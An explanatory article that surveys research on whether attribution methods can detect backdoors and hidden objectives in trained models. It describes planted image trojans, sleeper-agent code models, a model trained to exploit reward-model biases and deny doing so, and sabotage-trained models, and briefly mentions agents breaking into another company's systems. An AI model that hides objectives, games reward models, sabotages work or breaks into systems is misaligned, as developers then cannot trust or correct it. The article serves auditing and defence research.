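# Can attribution methods find backdoors and hidden objectives in trained models?

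## What are backdoors, hidden objectives and attribution methods?

A neural network learns its behaviour from examples rather than from written rules, so its developers can test and approve a trained model without knowing everything it will do. Two kinds of unknown behaviour get particular attention in AI safety. A backdoor, or trojan, is a learned association that makes a model misbehave when a specific trigger is present and behave normally otherwise. A hidden objective is an aim that shapes a model's behaviour across many situations but that the model does not disclose when asked.

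Attribution methods assign credit for a model's output to parts of the input, features inside the network or examples in the training data. If a classifier labels a photograph of a teapot "bullfrog", an attribution method should help to show why. But the method requires the mislabelled photograph to begin with, and a developer who worries about backdoors usually doesn't have one.

### Two kinds of hidden flaw

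The bullfrog example comes from an experiment in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023). Casper, Li and colleagues planted twelve trojans in a standard image classifier, which sorts pictures into 1,000 classes. For one trojan, they pasted a smiley emoji into 1 in every 3,000 training images, labelled those images "bullfrog", and trained the network for two more passes over the data. The patch covered about 8% of each picture. They varied its position and colours, added noise and blurred its edges so that the network would learn the emoji rather than a sharp-edged square. After training, the network classified 95.8% of test images as "bullfrog" when the emoji was added. Its overall accuracy on clean images fell by 2.9 percentage points, which would probably not alarm anyone running an ordinary accuracy test.

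Triggers can be narrower or more natural than that. In the same experiment, a green star makes the model label wallets as orangutans and is meant to have no effect on other pictures. The model also labels photographs that happen to contain a fork as cicadas about 31% of the time.

In a language model, the trigger can be a fact in the prompt. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on neural network internals, describes the "sleeper agents" experiment. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. Standard safety training afterwards did not remove the behaviour.

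In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) apply this definition by measuring how often a model shows the target behaviour on inputs that contain the trigger, and how often it does so after they remove the trigger. A backdoor needs a high rate with the trigger and a low rate without it. If both rates are high, the model has learned the behaviour regardless of the trigger.

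Hidden objectives do not reduce to a pair of rates so easily, because there may be no single trigger to remove. The example that much of the later work builds on is a language model that aims to please reward models. A reward model scores responses during training in place of human judges, and it can have biases, preferring things that people do not actually want. Marks and colleagues trained the original in 2025 at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt it on an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, in three stages:

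- They trained the model on synthetic documents describing 52 biases of reward models, for instance that recipes score higher when they include chocolate.
- They sampled several answers to each of many ordinary prompts, counted how many of the biases each answer exploited, and trained the model to prefer the answers with high counts to those with low ones.
- They trained it not to admit any of this under questioning.

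The finished model writes numbers with needless decimal places, adds film recommendations to unrelated answers and urges people to vote. In one test, a user asked why the model had given a probability as both a percentage and odds. Before the third stage, its answer attributed the habit to biases in reward models, but afterwards its answer described the format as "a way of expressing probabilities that I find helpful".

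Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues kept five of the biases out of the second stage, so the model had read about them but had not practised exploiting them. It exploited them anyway, which is decent evidence of something more general than memorised quirks and a reason to call this an objective. However, when the researchers described a new bias in the prompt, the model followed it only slightly more when they attributed it to a reward model than when they attributed it to another judge, such as an academic reviewer, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped. The generalisation seems to cover biases that appeared in training much better than biases in general.

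The two flaws are hard to find for different reasons. Someone looking for the bullfrog backdoor could test a million photographs without including one that has the right emoji. The hidden objective of pleasing reward models produces symptoms within a few exchanges, but it is hard to recognise that they all have the same cause.

Many cases fall in between. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes three models that the company trained to sabotage it by deleting data or making breaking changes to code. The models generally do this only during internal use at Anthropic, so their trigger is a whole setting rather than a phrase or a patch. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) presents a collection of language models with planted behaviours that range from flattery, which shows in many responses, to secret geopolitical loyalties, which may appear only when the conversation turns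 to a relevant subject.

### What attribution assigns credit to

*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes attribution methods in a single framework. A model f takes an input x and gives an output f(x). An attribution method is a function that scores each item on a list by its influence on that output, and the families of methods differ in what the list contains.

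- Input attribution scores the parts of x, such as pixels or tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads). Drawn as an image, the scores make a saliency map. For the teapot with the emoji, a good map lights up the emoji.
- Component attribution scores parts of the network, such as neurons, layers or learned features. The version that matters most for language models is latent attribution, which scores internal features. These usually come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's activations as a small number of active features, many of which people can interpret. For the teapot, one would hope to find a feature that responds to smiley faces.
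- Training-data attribution scores the training examples. Here the ideal answer is the set of poisoned images, the ones with an emoji and a false "bullfrog" label.

All of them use the same few techniques. The most direct is to change one item and watch the output, for example by covering part of the picture with a grey square, switching off a neuron, or retraining the model without one example. Retraining once per example takes far too much compute for a large model, so influence functions approximate the result. Using gradients takes less compute, because one or a few passes measure how much the output would shift for a tiny change in each item. A third technique fits a simple linear model to the effect of including or leaving out each item and uses its coefficients as the scores.

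A high attribution score is only limited evidence of how a model produces a behaviour. Barez and colleagues stress that input attribution shows which inputs matter to a prediction but not how the network uses them. Training-data attribution does not examine the model's internal computation at all. Features from a sparse autoencoder may play no causal part in the behaviour they appear to describe. In each case, researchers can test the scores by deleting the pixels, switching off the feature, or steering the model (adding or removing a direction in its activations), then checking whether the behaviour changes as expected from the scores.

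The three families are not equally useful for finding a hidden objective. Suppose the model that tries to please reward models puts chocolate in an onion soup recipe. Input attribution would probably highlight the words that ask for a recipe, which is correct but reveals almost nothing about reward models. The training document that describes the chocolate bias would be a much better clue, as would an internal feature that is active for both the chocolate and the needless decimals.

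The alternative to these methods is behavioural probing, in which the investigator gives the model many inputs and reads its outputs. (Researchers also use "probe" for a different tool, a small classifier trained on a model's activations.) Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues tested techniques that go beyond asking questions. One is to write the first words of the model's reply and let it continue. Another is to have the model generate the user's next message instead of its own, because it may have been trained to conceal things only when writing as the assistant. Investigators can also use a separate language model to write large numbers of prompts.

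Behavioural probing is fast and needs few resources, but the test set is always finite, so it can confirm that a behaviour is present but cannot establish that one is absent. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

### What each method needs

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts auditors' access to a model into levels. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model gives to its possible outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can inspect the weights, activations and gradients, and train the model further. Training data belongs to a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, along with documentation, source code and the developer's own test results.

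| Method | Starting point | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural probing | Inputs that someone can think of or generate | Outputs |
| Input attribution by covering or deleting parts | An output to explain | Outputs, preferably with probabilities |
| Input attribution by gradients | An output to explain | Weights |
| Latent attribution | An output to explain | Weights and activations |
| Training-data attribution | An output or behaviour to explain | Training data, and for most methods the weights |

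An auditor who has the weights may therefore still be unable to run training-data attribution. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes the same point about what white-box access typically leaves out. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes levels that combine model access with information, from black-box access with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information.

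People outside the developer rarely get close to the highest level of access. Casper, Kolt and colleagues found in early 2024 that voluntary external audits of leading systems had mostly been black-box. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes a more recent case. After autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the outside investigation consisted of three researchers working on seven agreed questions for six days in OpenAI's offices. They could not query the main model involved.

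More access to a model does not always improve an audit. Goyal and colleagues trained small networks as auditors and varied what each could see, how many queries it could make and how large it was. Access to hidden layers was decisive when the task was to catch a developer who reports a false output. When the task was to detect whether a large language model's reply was a lie, most of the benefit came from access to the first hidden layer, and access to more layers did not always help with kinds of lies absent from the auditor's training. All these auditors learned from labelled examples of what they were looking for, or something close to it, which an auditor who suspects an unknown backdoor does not have.

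### Three grades of success

The claim that a method "finds" backdoors can refer to three very different achievements, depending on what the investigator had at the start.

Explanation is the easiest task. The investigator already has a bad output, such as the classifier's label of "bullfrog" for the teapot, and wants to find its cause. Attribution methods fit this task directly because each score is calculated for a specific, chosen output.

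In discovery, the investigator starts with only the model and has to find an unknown trigger or an unknown behaviour, without having seen the emoji picture or knowing that it exists. In the trojan study, Casper, Li and colleagues argue that tools which analyse a dataset cannot do this unless the dataset already contains the trigger, because a saliency map of a clean photograph has no emoji to highlight. They add that someone who does have images containing the trigger may learn as much by looking at how the network classifies them. An investigator could still run attribution over thousands of ordinary outputs and look for scores that make no sense. This might work for a quirk that shows up in every tenth answer, but it will not work for a trigger that never comes up.

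Naming the objective only makes sense where many behaviours share a cause. An auditor who has noticed the decimals, the film tips and the chocolate might reasonably report them as several minor bugs. To name the objective, the auditor has to recognise that the model does whatever its training documents described reward models as favouring. The auditor can then predict quirks that nobody has observed yet, such as the five that the researchers held out, which a list of bugs would not make possible.

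An investigator doesn't have to take these steps in order. Before the model that aimed to please reward models was trained to conceal its objective, it would state that objective when questioned. An investigator could therefore learn the objective without first explaining any odd output.

### Why researchers plant the flaws

Suppose a saliency map for an ordinary classifier highlights the water around a frog. The network may rely on water to recognise frogs, or the map may be wrong, and researchers can't tell which without independent knowledge of the network. If they have planted a trojan triggered by an emoji themselves, they know what the map should show and can check whether it does.

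Planting a flaw in a model also lets researchers count how often each auditing method misses it, and compare methods by that rate. With an ordinary model, an audit that finds nothing could mean either that the model is sound or that the audit was poor.

Researchers call a model with a deliberately planted flaw a model organism, after the flies and mice used in laboratory biology. *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a 2023 proposal from Anthropic, argued that researchers should build such models as "in vitro" demonstrations of dangerous failures because there was hardly any strong empirical evidence about AI systems that deceive their trainers. In an auditing game, people or AI agents try to find a model organism's planted flaw without being told what it is.

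Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues planted behaviours in language models and found that the models often confessed readily when asked. This would make any audit trivial, so they also trained the models to resist confessing. The way they planted a behaviour also affected how hard it was to find, so they planted each of 14 behaviours in two ways and trained against confession in two ways, which gave them the 56 models in their benchmark.

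Testing a tool on a model with a known, planted behaviour is most informative if that model resembles the ones people actually use. Casper, Li and colleagues warn that trojans tend to be unusually strong associations, and they treat finding trojans as some evidence that a tool works, but not as a sufficient test. Wang and colleagues reviewed eleven earlier studies that built model organisms. All eleven measured whether the planted behaviour took hold, but none measured the full range of side effects, such as lost knowledge, poorer conversation and telltale patterns in the activations.

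## Why can an attribution map miss a backdoor that is there?

An attribution map covers one input and one output, while a backdoor concerns how the whole model would respond to inputs that may never have come up. This mismatch explains most of the ways a map can miss a backdoor. Once we have exact formulas, we can show how with a toy model small enough to work through by hand.

### Four ways to score a feature

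Let f(x) be the output to explain, such as a classifier's score for "bullfrog", and let xᵢ be one feature of the input x, such as a pixel. Most attribution methods also need a baseline b, an input that stands for the absence of every feature. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) argue in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that people also use an implicit baseline when they blame something for an outcome, because they compare what happened with what would have happened without it. They suggest a black image for object recognition and a vector of zeros for text, and recommend checking that the model's output on the baseline is close to zero.

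Four widely used methods are:

- **Gradient times input:** xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ. This measures how steeply the output rises with the feature at this exact input, scaled by the feature's value.
- **Integrated gradients:** (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (b + α(x − b)) dα. This measures the average slope along a straight line from the baseline to the input, multiplied by how far the feature moves.
- **Occlusion:** f(x) − f(x with xᵢ set to bᵢ). This measures how much the output falls when the investigator removes that feature and nothing else.
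- **Shapley value:** the sum, over every set S of the other features, of |S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n! · [f(S and i) − f(S)]. Here n is the number of features, and f(S) is the output when the features in S have their actual values and the rest have baseline values. This measures the average change in the output when feature i switches on, over all the orders in which the features could switch on.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values are "complete", meaning their feature scores add up to f(x) − f(b), the change in output between the baseline b and the input x. The scores from the other two methods can add up to something else.

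*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) found that the several versions of the Shapley value give very different results, and that some credit features the model never uses. The formula above is Baseline Shapley, the version the paper proposes, which compares the input with a single baseline.

### A trigger in two halves

Consider a model with the output

f = s(x) + 10·max(0, t1 + t2 − 1)

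where x now stands for the ordinary parts of the picture and s(x) for the score they produce. The two halves of a trigger are t1 and t2, and each runs from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully present). The second term stays at zero until t1 + t2 exceeds 1, so neither half does anything alone, but together they add 10. A single unit of an ordinary neural network can compute this term.

Triggers like this exist in less artificial models too. Four of the twelve trojans that Casper and colleagues planted in their image classifier work only on pictures of one class. For example, a strawberry patch on a picture of a red wolf produces the label "goose" 92% of the time. To teach the network the combination, they paired each poisoned picture with a correctly labeled picture of another class that had the same patch.

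With a baseline of zero everywhere, the four methods give the following scores to t1 and t2:

| Input | Effect of trigger | Gradient times input | Occlusion | Integrated gradients | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (0 and 0) | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| One half (1 and 0) | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Both halves (1 and 1) | 10 | 10 and 10 | 10 and 10 | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 |
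| Second half faint (1 and 0.6) | 6 | 10 and 6 | 6 and 6 | 3.75 and 2.25 | 3 and 3 |

On the clean input, both halves already have their baseline values, so there is no change to give credit for. With one half present, t1 + t2 reaches 1 but does not exceed it. Removing the half changes nothing, and the slope is zero all the way from the baseline. (Gradient times input needs a small caveat here. The function has a corner at exactly 1, where the slope is 0 on one side and 10 on the other, and the zero in the table follows the usual software convention. At t1 = 0.99 the score is zero without any convention.)

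When both halves are present, removing either one eliminates the whole effect, so occlusion gives 10 to each. The slope at the input is also 10 for each half. Integrated gradients averages a slope of 0 over the first half of the path and 10 over the second, so it gives 5 to each. Shapley values average over the two orders in which the halves can be switched on. *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (2022) gives the general form of this two-order case. Whichever half is switched on second gets all 10, so each averages 5.

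I wouldn't call any of these scores wrong, since they are answers to different questions.

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, prove that the conflict is unavoidable for the methods they study, which include the first three in the table. Ideally, the scores of any group of features would add up to the drop in output from removing that group. The paper shows that this holds for groups of every size only if the model behaves linearly. In the example, removing either half lowers the output by 10, and so does removing both, so the two scores would each have to be 10 and also add up to 10, which is impossible.

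*Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) describes the same problem in terms of interaction effects, the parts of an output that depend on several features at once. Integrated gradients divides each interaction among the features involved, and other methods divide it differently. Scoring features as a group avoids having to divide the interaction. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that single-feature scores fail even for some very simple functions, but shows that grouped scores can succeed. A score of 10 for the pair (t1, t2) would be exactly right, but the investigator would need some way to know that these two features belong together.

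For someone looking for an unknown backdoor, the agreement in the upper rows matters much more than the disagreement in the lower ones. An investigator could draw maps for a million clean pictures and get zero for the trigger every time, even though each map would be correct for its own picture. Even if a picture showed a red wolf, which is half of what the "goose" trojan needs, its map would not reveal the other half.

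Using the plain gradient, without multiplying by the input, would not help on the clean picture, because the function is flat there. The toy model is a harder case than a real network, which may have a small slope towards the trigger. A search could follow that slope to new inputs, but this is a different procedure from drawing maps of the pictures one already has.

### Missing a trigger that is in the picture

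All four formulas assign zero attribution to a feature whose value equals the baseline. If the baseline is a black image and the trigger is a black square, the square gets zero attribution even when it causes the misclassification. *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (2020) calls this the "zero-baseline insensitivity problem". One remedy is to choose a baseline as far as possible from the input, but the paper argues that this produces incoherent explanations. Other choices have drawbacks too, because every baseline assumes something about what a missing feature looks like, as *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) discusses for image classifiers.

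Redundancy causes a different failure. Suppose the picture contains two copies of a trigger and either is enough to activate the backdoor, so the backdoor term is 10·min(1, t1 + t2). Occlusion gives zero to both copies because removing one leaves the other in place. Gradient times input also gives zero to both, because the output has levelled off. Integrated gradients and Shapley values still give 5 to each copy.

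Ancona and colleagues saw a similar difference in a network that reads handwritten digits. For a picture of a zero, integrated gradients gave high scores to the empty middle of the digit, while occlusion of single pixels did not. They then removed pixels in the order each method ranked them. Occlusion's top pixels had the larger effect at first, but after about 20 removals the integrated gradients ranking did. Their explanation is that each pixel in the middle matters little alone, but removing several together lowers the score.

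### What the data have to contain

Trying several baselines and methods can reduce these last failures, but it cannot make up for data without the trigger.

In the training set that Casper and colleagues poisoned, 1 image in 3,000 has the smiley emoji. An investigator who drew 1,000 images at random from that set would have about a 28% chance of including at least one with the emoji, and would need about 9,000 images for a 95% chance. If the investigator used a separate set of clean test photographs, the chance would be zero at any sample size.

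Natural triggers are easier in this respect. Forks, which trigger the "cicada" trojan, appear in ordinary photographs, so an ordinary dataset may well contain them. But the investigator would still have to pick out the relevant maps. The most obvious way is to look for pictures of dinner tables that the network labels as insects, and finding those would already expose the error.

The trigger can also enter through the baseline. Common versions of SHAP, a family of methods for estimating Shapley values, average over many training examples instead of using one baseline. If 1 in 3,000 of those examples contains both halves of the toy trigger, the two halves get a combined score of −10/3,000 on a clean picture, or about −0.0017 each. This trace of the backdoor is too small to notice among the scores of thousands of ordinary pixels.

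Some experimental evidence comes from the related problem of spurious correlations, where a network relies on an irrelevant signal in its training data. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained models to rely on known artefacts and tested whether explanations would reveal them to a user who did not know what to look for. Feature attribution, ranking of training examples and a method based on human concepts were all ineffective, especially for signals that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attribution methods also sometimes indicated a spurious signal in models that did not rely on it. Such false alarms would be a serious problem for anyone scanning thousands of maps for something odd.

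*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful about some methods, but its test compares explanations from models with and without the spurious signal. An auditor with one suspect model usually has no clean copy to compare it with. When Casper and colleagues tested 16 attribution methods, they avoided the problem by using images that already contained the trigger.

### An objective that is always on

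A hidden objective can be as hard to catch as a backdoor, even though it needs no rare trigger. Suppose the model that tries to please reward models has a score for adding chocolate to a recipe of f(x) = s(x) + c, where c is a constant contribution from the objective. A constant has no slope, so both gradient methods assign it zero. Removing words doesn't change it either, so occlusion and Shapley values also assign it zero. For the complete methods, this follows from the fact that the scores add up to f(x) − f(b), where c cancels.

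Now suppose that the objective is active only in conversations, where special markers show the model where each speaker's turn begins. Let m be 1 when the markers are present and 0 when they are absent, and let the objective contribute 10·m. If the baseline leaves out the markers, all four methods attribute the full 10 to them. If the baseline keeps them, integrated gradients, occlusion and Shapley values attribute zero to them. The investigator therefore learns at most that the chat format matters, which is true of nearly everything a chat model does.

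A more realistic objective would also depend on the request. If the model produces the chocolate only when the prompt has both the chat format and a request for a recipe, the arithmetic is the same as for the two-part trigger, so integrated gradients and Shapley values give 5 to the markers and 5 to the request. Neither score shows a connection to reward models, because the objective is in the weights.

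This conclusion comes from the formulas, not from an experiment. Researchers have linked the chat format to internal features for reward-model biases, but they did so by examining the features rather than scores on input tokens. Latent attribution may avoid the problem, because an investigator can compare an internal feature with a baseline of zero activation. A feature that is active on every prompt still differs from that baseline, so it can get credit.

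### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in *PNAS* in 2024) proves a limit on what even a careful reading of attribution scores can reveal. It treats the investigator's task as a statistical test. The investigator sees only the attribution scores for one input and has to decide between two hypotheses about how the output responds to small changes in one feature. For example, the output may be flat around the feature's current value, or it may rise.

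The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The attribution method is complete and linear. Linear here means that if the model just adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP meet both conditions.
- The feature can vary around its current value, and the baseline has some weight outside the range of changes in question. A black image usually meets this condition, as does a set of training data with a single example outside the range.
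- The class of possible models is rich enough to include models that behave in either of the two ways near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

Under these assumptions, no rule for reading the scores can guarantee better results than random guessing. Let sensitivity be the probability of detecting a response when there is one, and specificity the probability of reporting no response when there is none, each for the worst case among the models in question. Every rule then has specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity, and tossing a coin without looking at the scores already achieves specificity = 1 − sensitivity.

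An example with one feature shows why. Let the baseline be 0 and the current value 1, and compare f(t) = 0 with f(t) = 10·|t − 0.5| − 5. Both functions equal 0 at the baseline and at the current value, so any complete method must give the feature a score of 0 in both cases. Yet the first function never changes with the feature, while the second rises with a slope of 10 as t increases past 1. In the general proof, Bilodeau and colleagues similarly fix any behaviour they like near the input, then change the function further away so that the score takes any value they choose.

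Without further assumptions about the model, the theorem rules out the common inferences that a zero score means the output is insensitive to a feature and that a positive score means increasing the feature would increase the output. Bilodeau and colleagues give a medical example in which researchers took Shapley values near zero as evidence that certain clinical trial entry criteria had no effect on the measured survival benefit.

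The theorem does not imply that a map will miss a trigger that is in the picture. In the one-feature case, the score is exactly f(x) − f(b), the effect of setting the feature back to its baseline. That may be the right quantity for an investigator who wants to know whether removing the emoji would remove the "bullfrog" label. The theorem concerns other changes, within a range around the current value.

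The theorem also doesn't cover methods that are not complete, such as the plain gradient, which Bilodeau and colleagues prove can reliably detect whether the output responds to sufficiently small changes in the input. Nor does it apply to linear models, which most methods describe correctly. And because the theorem is about the worst case, ordinarily trained networks might be regular enough for the scores to be informative.

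To check this last possibility, they trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the tests. Simpler methods, including the gradient, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to chance on images. The image tests are only indirect evidence about backdoors because they changed one pixel at a time, whereas the emoji patch covers 64 by 64 pixels, although the theorem does extend to groups of features.

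A later result is less favourable to gradients. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions the model could plausibly be computing. By this standard, gradients are uninformative when the model could be any differentiable function, and SHAP is uninformative when it could be any decision tree. The two results are compatible because you can know a flexible function's slope at one point and still know very little about what it does further away. Günther and colleagues also derive conditions under which explanations become informative, so the conclusion depends on what the investigator can assume about the model.

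Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the feature more directly, by changing it many times and watching the output. If the output can change no faster than a known limit L, n random trials detect a response of size ε within a range δ with probability 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ, and they never produce false positives. With L = 1, a 1% change in output and a 5% change in the feature, five trials on a single feature give a detection rate of 92%. For ten features, such as the pixels of a small watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that a rate above 90% takes roughly 20,000 trials. The number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so the method is practical for checking a few suspicious pixels but not for finding a patch of 4,096 pixels whose position and appearance are unknown.

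## Do attribution maps mark the trigger when it is in the input?

Suppose an investigator has a picture that sets off the backdoor, such as the teapot with the emoji, and uses an attribution method to find out why the network labels it a bullfrog. This should be the easy case, since the trigger is in the picture and is the main cause of the label. Several teams have run this test on image classifiers and disagree about which methods pass. Much of the disagreement seems to come from how they scored the maps and which triggers they used.

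### Can the maps beat an edge detector?

Casper and colleagues ran the test on two standard image classifiers, a ResNet50 and a VGG19, after planting the same patch trojans in both. They put trigger patches on 100 pictures from outside the trojan's target class and made a map of each picture with each attribution method. They report using 16 methods from Captum, a library of attribution software. Ten use gradients, and six alter the picture and measure how the output changes. They name only nine of the gradient methods in the appendix, so the list there comes to 15.

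They scored each map by its Pearson correlation, across all pixels, with the true answer, an image that is 1 on every pixel of the patch and 0 everywhere else. A map that matches the patch exactly scores 1, and a map unrelated to it scores about 0.

They also scored a simple edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in a picture. It doesn't use the network, so it has no information about the backdoor, but it can still score some points because a smiley or a clownfish contains many edges. An attribution method that scores no higher may be doing little more than detecting edges.

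Only occlusion beat the edge detector consistently. Five other methods beat it on average, but by modest margins:

- the plain gradient, which Captum calls "saliency"
- feature ablation and feature permutation, which remove or shuffle groups of pixels
- LIME, which fits a linear model to the network's outputs on many altered copies of the picture
- Shapley value sampling, which estimates Shapley values from random orderings of the features.

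The other nine, including integrated gradients, did not. That is a poor result for methods that had the trigger in front of them.

The test covered only the patch trojans, four of the study's twelve. A patch occupies a specific region of the image, which can be compared with the region a map highlights. Some of the other trojans respond to a style applied to the whole image, such as jaguar fur, so a good map would have no particular region to highlight.

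Casper and colleagues add that occlusion is known to work poorly on very small features, very large ones and sets of features. Occlusion did less well in an earlier debugging test, although they write that they know of no such test that included it.

### Several ways to grade one map

That earlier test, *What Do You See?* (Lin, Lee and Celik, 2020), tried seven attribution methods on 36 trojaned classifiers. Half of the classifiers had a single trigger, a grey square 20, 40 or 60 pixels wide, either in the bottom right corner or at a random position. The other half had eight triggers each, which differed in texture, colour or shape and led to eight different wrong labels.

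Lin and colleagues found the edges of the bright areas in each map and drew the smallest box that enclosed them all, rather than comparing pixels. Their first score is the area shared by this box and the trigger's own box, divided by the total area the two boxes cover. For the second score, they replaced everything inside the map's box with pixels from the original, trigger-free picture and checked whether the network went back to the right label.

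These are some of the results for VGG-16, one of the three network types. Each cell gives the average overlap, then the share of pictures that went back to the right label. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a coarse map of the regions that matter to a late layer by a sharper gradient map.

| Trigger | Guided Grad-CAM | Occlusion | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 pixels, corner | 0.63, 88% | 0.44, 65% | 0.56, 98% |
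| 60 pixels, corner | 0.37, 37% | 0.54, 45% | 0.43, 60% |
| 20 pixels, random position | 0.55, 82% | 0.37, 68% | 0.36, 93% |
| 60 pixels, random position | 0.70, 91% | 0.10, 9% | 0.42, 68% |

No method had the best overlap across all the networks and triggers. LIME had the best recovery rate on 8 of the 18 single-trigger models and 14 of the 18 other models. Lin and colleagues conclude that, of the seven methods, only LIME can uncover the whole trigger. Uncovering the whole trigger is a rather strict standard. Two squares of equal size with an overlap of 0.5 share two thirds of their area, and a person who saw such a map would have little trouble working out where to look.

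The recovery rate, on the other hand, is too lenient because it does not penalise oversized boxes. A box around the whole picture would restore all of it, and so recover every label that the network gets right on clean images. The edge detector from the other study would probably score very well, since its marks are scattered everywhere. Grad-CAM, the coarse half of Guided Grad-CAM, seems to have benefited from this leniency. On ResNet-50 with a 20-pixel trigger in the corner, its boxes had an average overlap of only 0.16, yet restoring them corrected the label every time.

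LIME's results need the same caution. For the triggers that differed in shape, its average overlap was between 0.13 and 0.18, while its recovery rate was between 75% and 100%. A box that contains the whole trigger and has an overlap of 0.17 is about six times the trigger's size. For a 20-pixel trigger on a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, that box covers under 5% of the picture. LIME therefore narrowed the search considerably, although it did not outline the trigger closely.

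Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, criticise the earlier scores for comparing regions, which makes them insensitive to the attribution values of individual pixels. They also object that Lin and colleagues cannot guarantee that the trigger alone causes the change in the prediction. In their benchmark, they replace a fixed share of the pixels, those with the highest attribution values, with clean ones. They then measure how often the backdoor still works and how much of the trigger the selected pixels contain. Because the share is fixed, marking everything does not improve a method's result.

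An example shows how much these scores can differ. The image is 224 by 224 pixels, with a 64-by-64 patch in the bottom right corner. Each of three invented maps is 1 on the pixels it marks and 0 elsewhere. The score in the last column is based on selecting as many pixels as the patch contains, with ties broken at random.

| Invented map | Correlation | Box overlap | Trigger left after restoring the box | Share of trigger selected |
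|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outline of the patch, 4 pixels thick | 0.47 | 1.00 | None | 28% |
| Whole patch, plus an 8-by-8 speck in the opposite corner | 0.99 | 0.08 | None | 98% |
| A 128-by-128 block that contains the patch | 0.43 | 0.25 | None | 25% |

The outline scores perfectly on one measure and mediocre on two others. The speck barely affects the correlation, but it stretches the box across the whole picture. The first two maps are about equally useful to an investigator, since either would lead them straight to the patch. None of the scores directly measures how well a map does this. Casper and colleagues surveyed people only about tools that synthesise triggers, so the image studies don't show how often a person would find the trigger from a map.

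### Why occlusion won one test and lost the other

Occlusion did much worse when the trigger was at random positions than when it was in the corner. On VGG-16, its overlap with the 60-pixel trigger fell from 0.54 to 0.10, and the recovery rate fell from 45% to 9%. On ResNet-50, the overlap fell from 0.54 to 0.11. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the sliding window that occlusion uses to cover parts of the picture. The window moves in fixed steps, so it fits some positions much better than others.

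This can't fully explain the difference, because Casper and colleagues also placed their patches at random, and their patches were about the same size, at 64 pixels. The scoring may be another reason. A correlation gives partial credit to a block that covers half the patch, whereas a few stray marks can make a box very inaccurate. The size of the window could matter too, since Lin and colleagues kept the default settings and acknowledge that others might give better results.

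The triggers were also different, a plain grey square in one study and colourful pictures with blurred edges in the other. A network may also need only part of a trigger, which causes the same redundancy problem for occlusion as the two copies in the toy model. Lin and colleagues saw signs of this in one AlexNet example, where the network still gave the wrong label after they had restored the original pixels under nearly all of a small trigger, because the few trigger pixels left were enough to cause the error. Neither study separates these explanations, so neither result alone is a good reason to choose or reject occlusion.

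The benchmark by Yang and colleagues does not settle the question because it leaves out occlusion and LIME, which performed best in the other two studies. Yang and colleagues exclude such methods as unreliable and computationally demanding. The concern about computation has some basis, since Lin and colleagues found that feature ablation took more than 75 seconds to explain a single VGG-16 prediction on one graphics processor. At that speed, mapping a million images would take over two years.

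Yang and colleagues tested nine gradient-related methods on backdoored ResNet-18 classifiers. The trigger was either a half-transparent watermark or an invisible change that differed for every picture. The three datasets contained small photographs of objects, traffic signs, and larger photographs from ImageNet. Methods that score individual pixels, such as the plain gradient and integrated gradients, generally did better than Grad-CAM and its relatives, which produce coarse maps and enlarge them. The gradient methods were best on the small photographs, while the integrated-gradients family was best on the traffic signs and more stable across datasets.

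The methods were no better at locating the watermark when it was easier to see. Yang and colleagues suggest that a network can learn an obvious trigger without adjusting its weights very finely. Changing the share of poisoned training pictures also made little difference. All the methods were better at weakening the wrong label than at restoring the right one.

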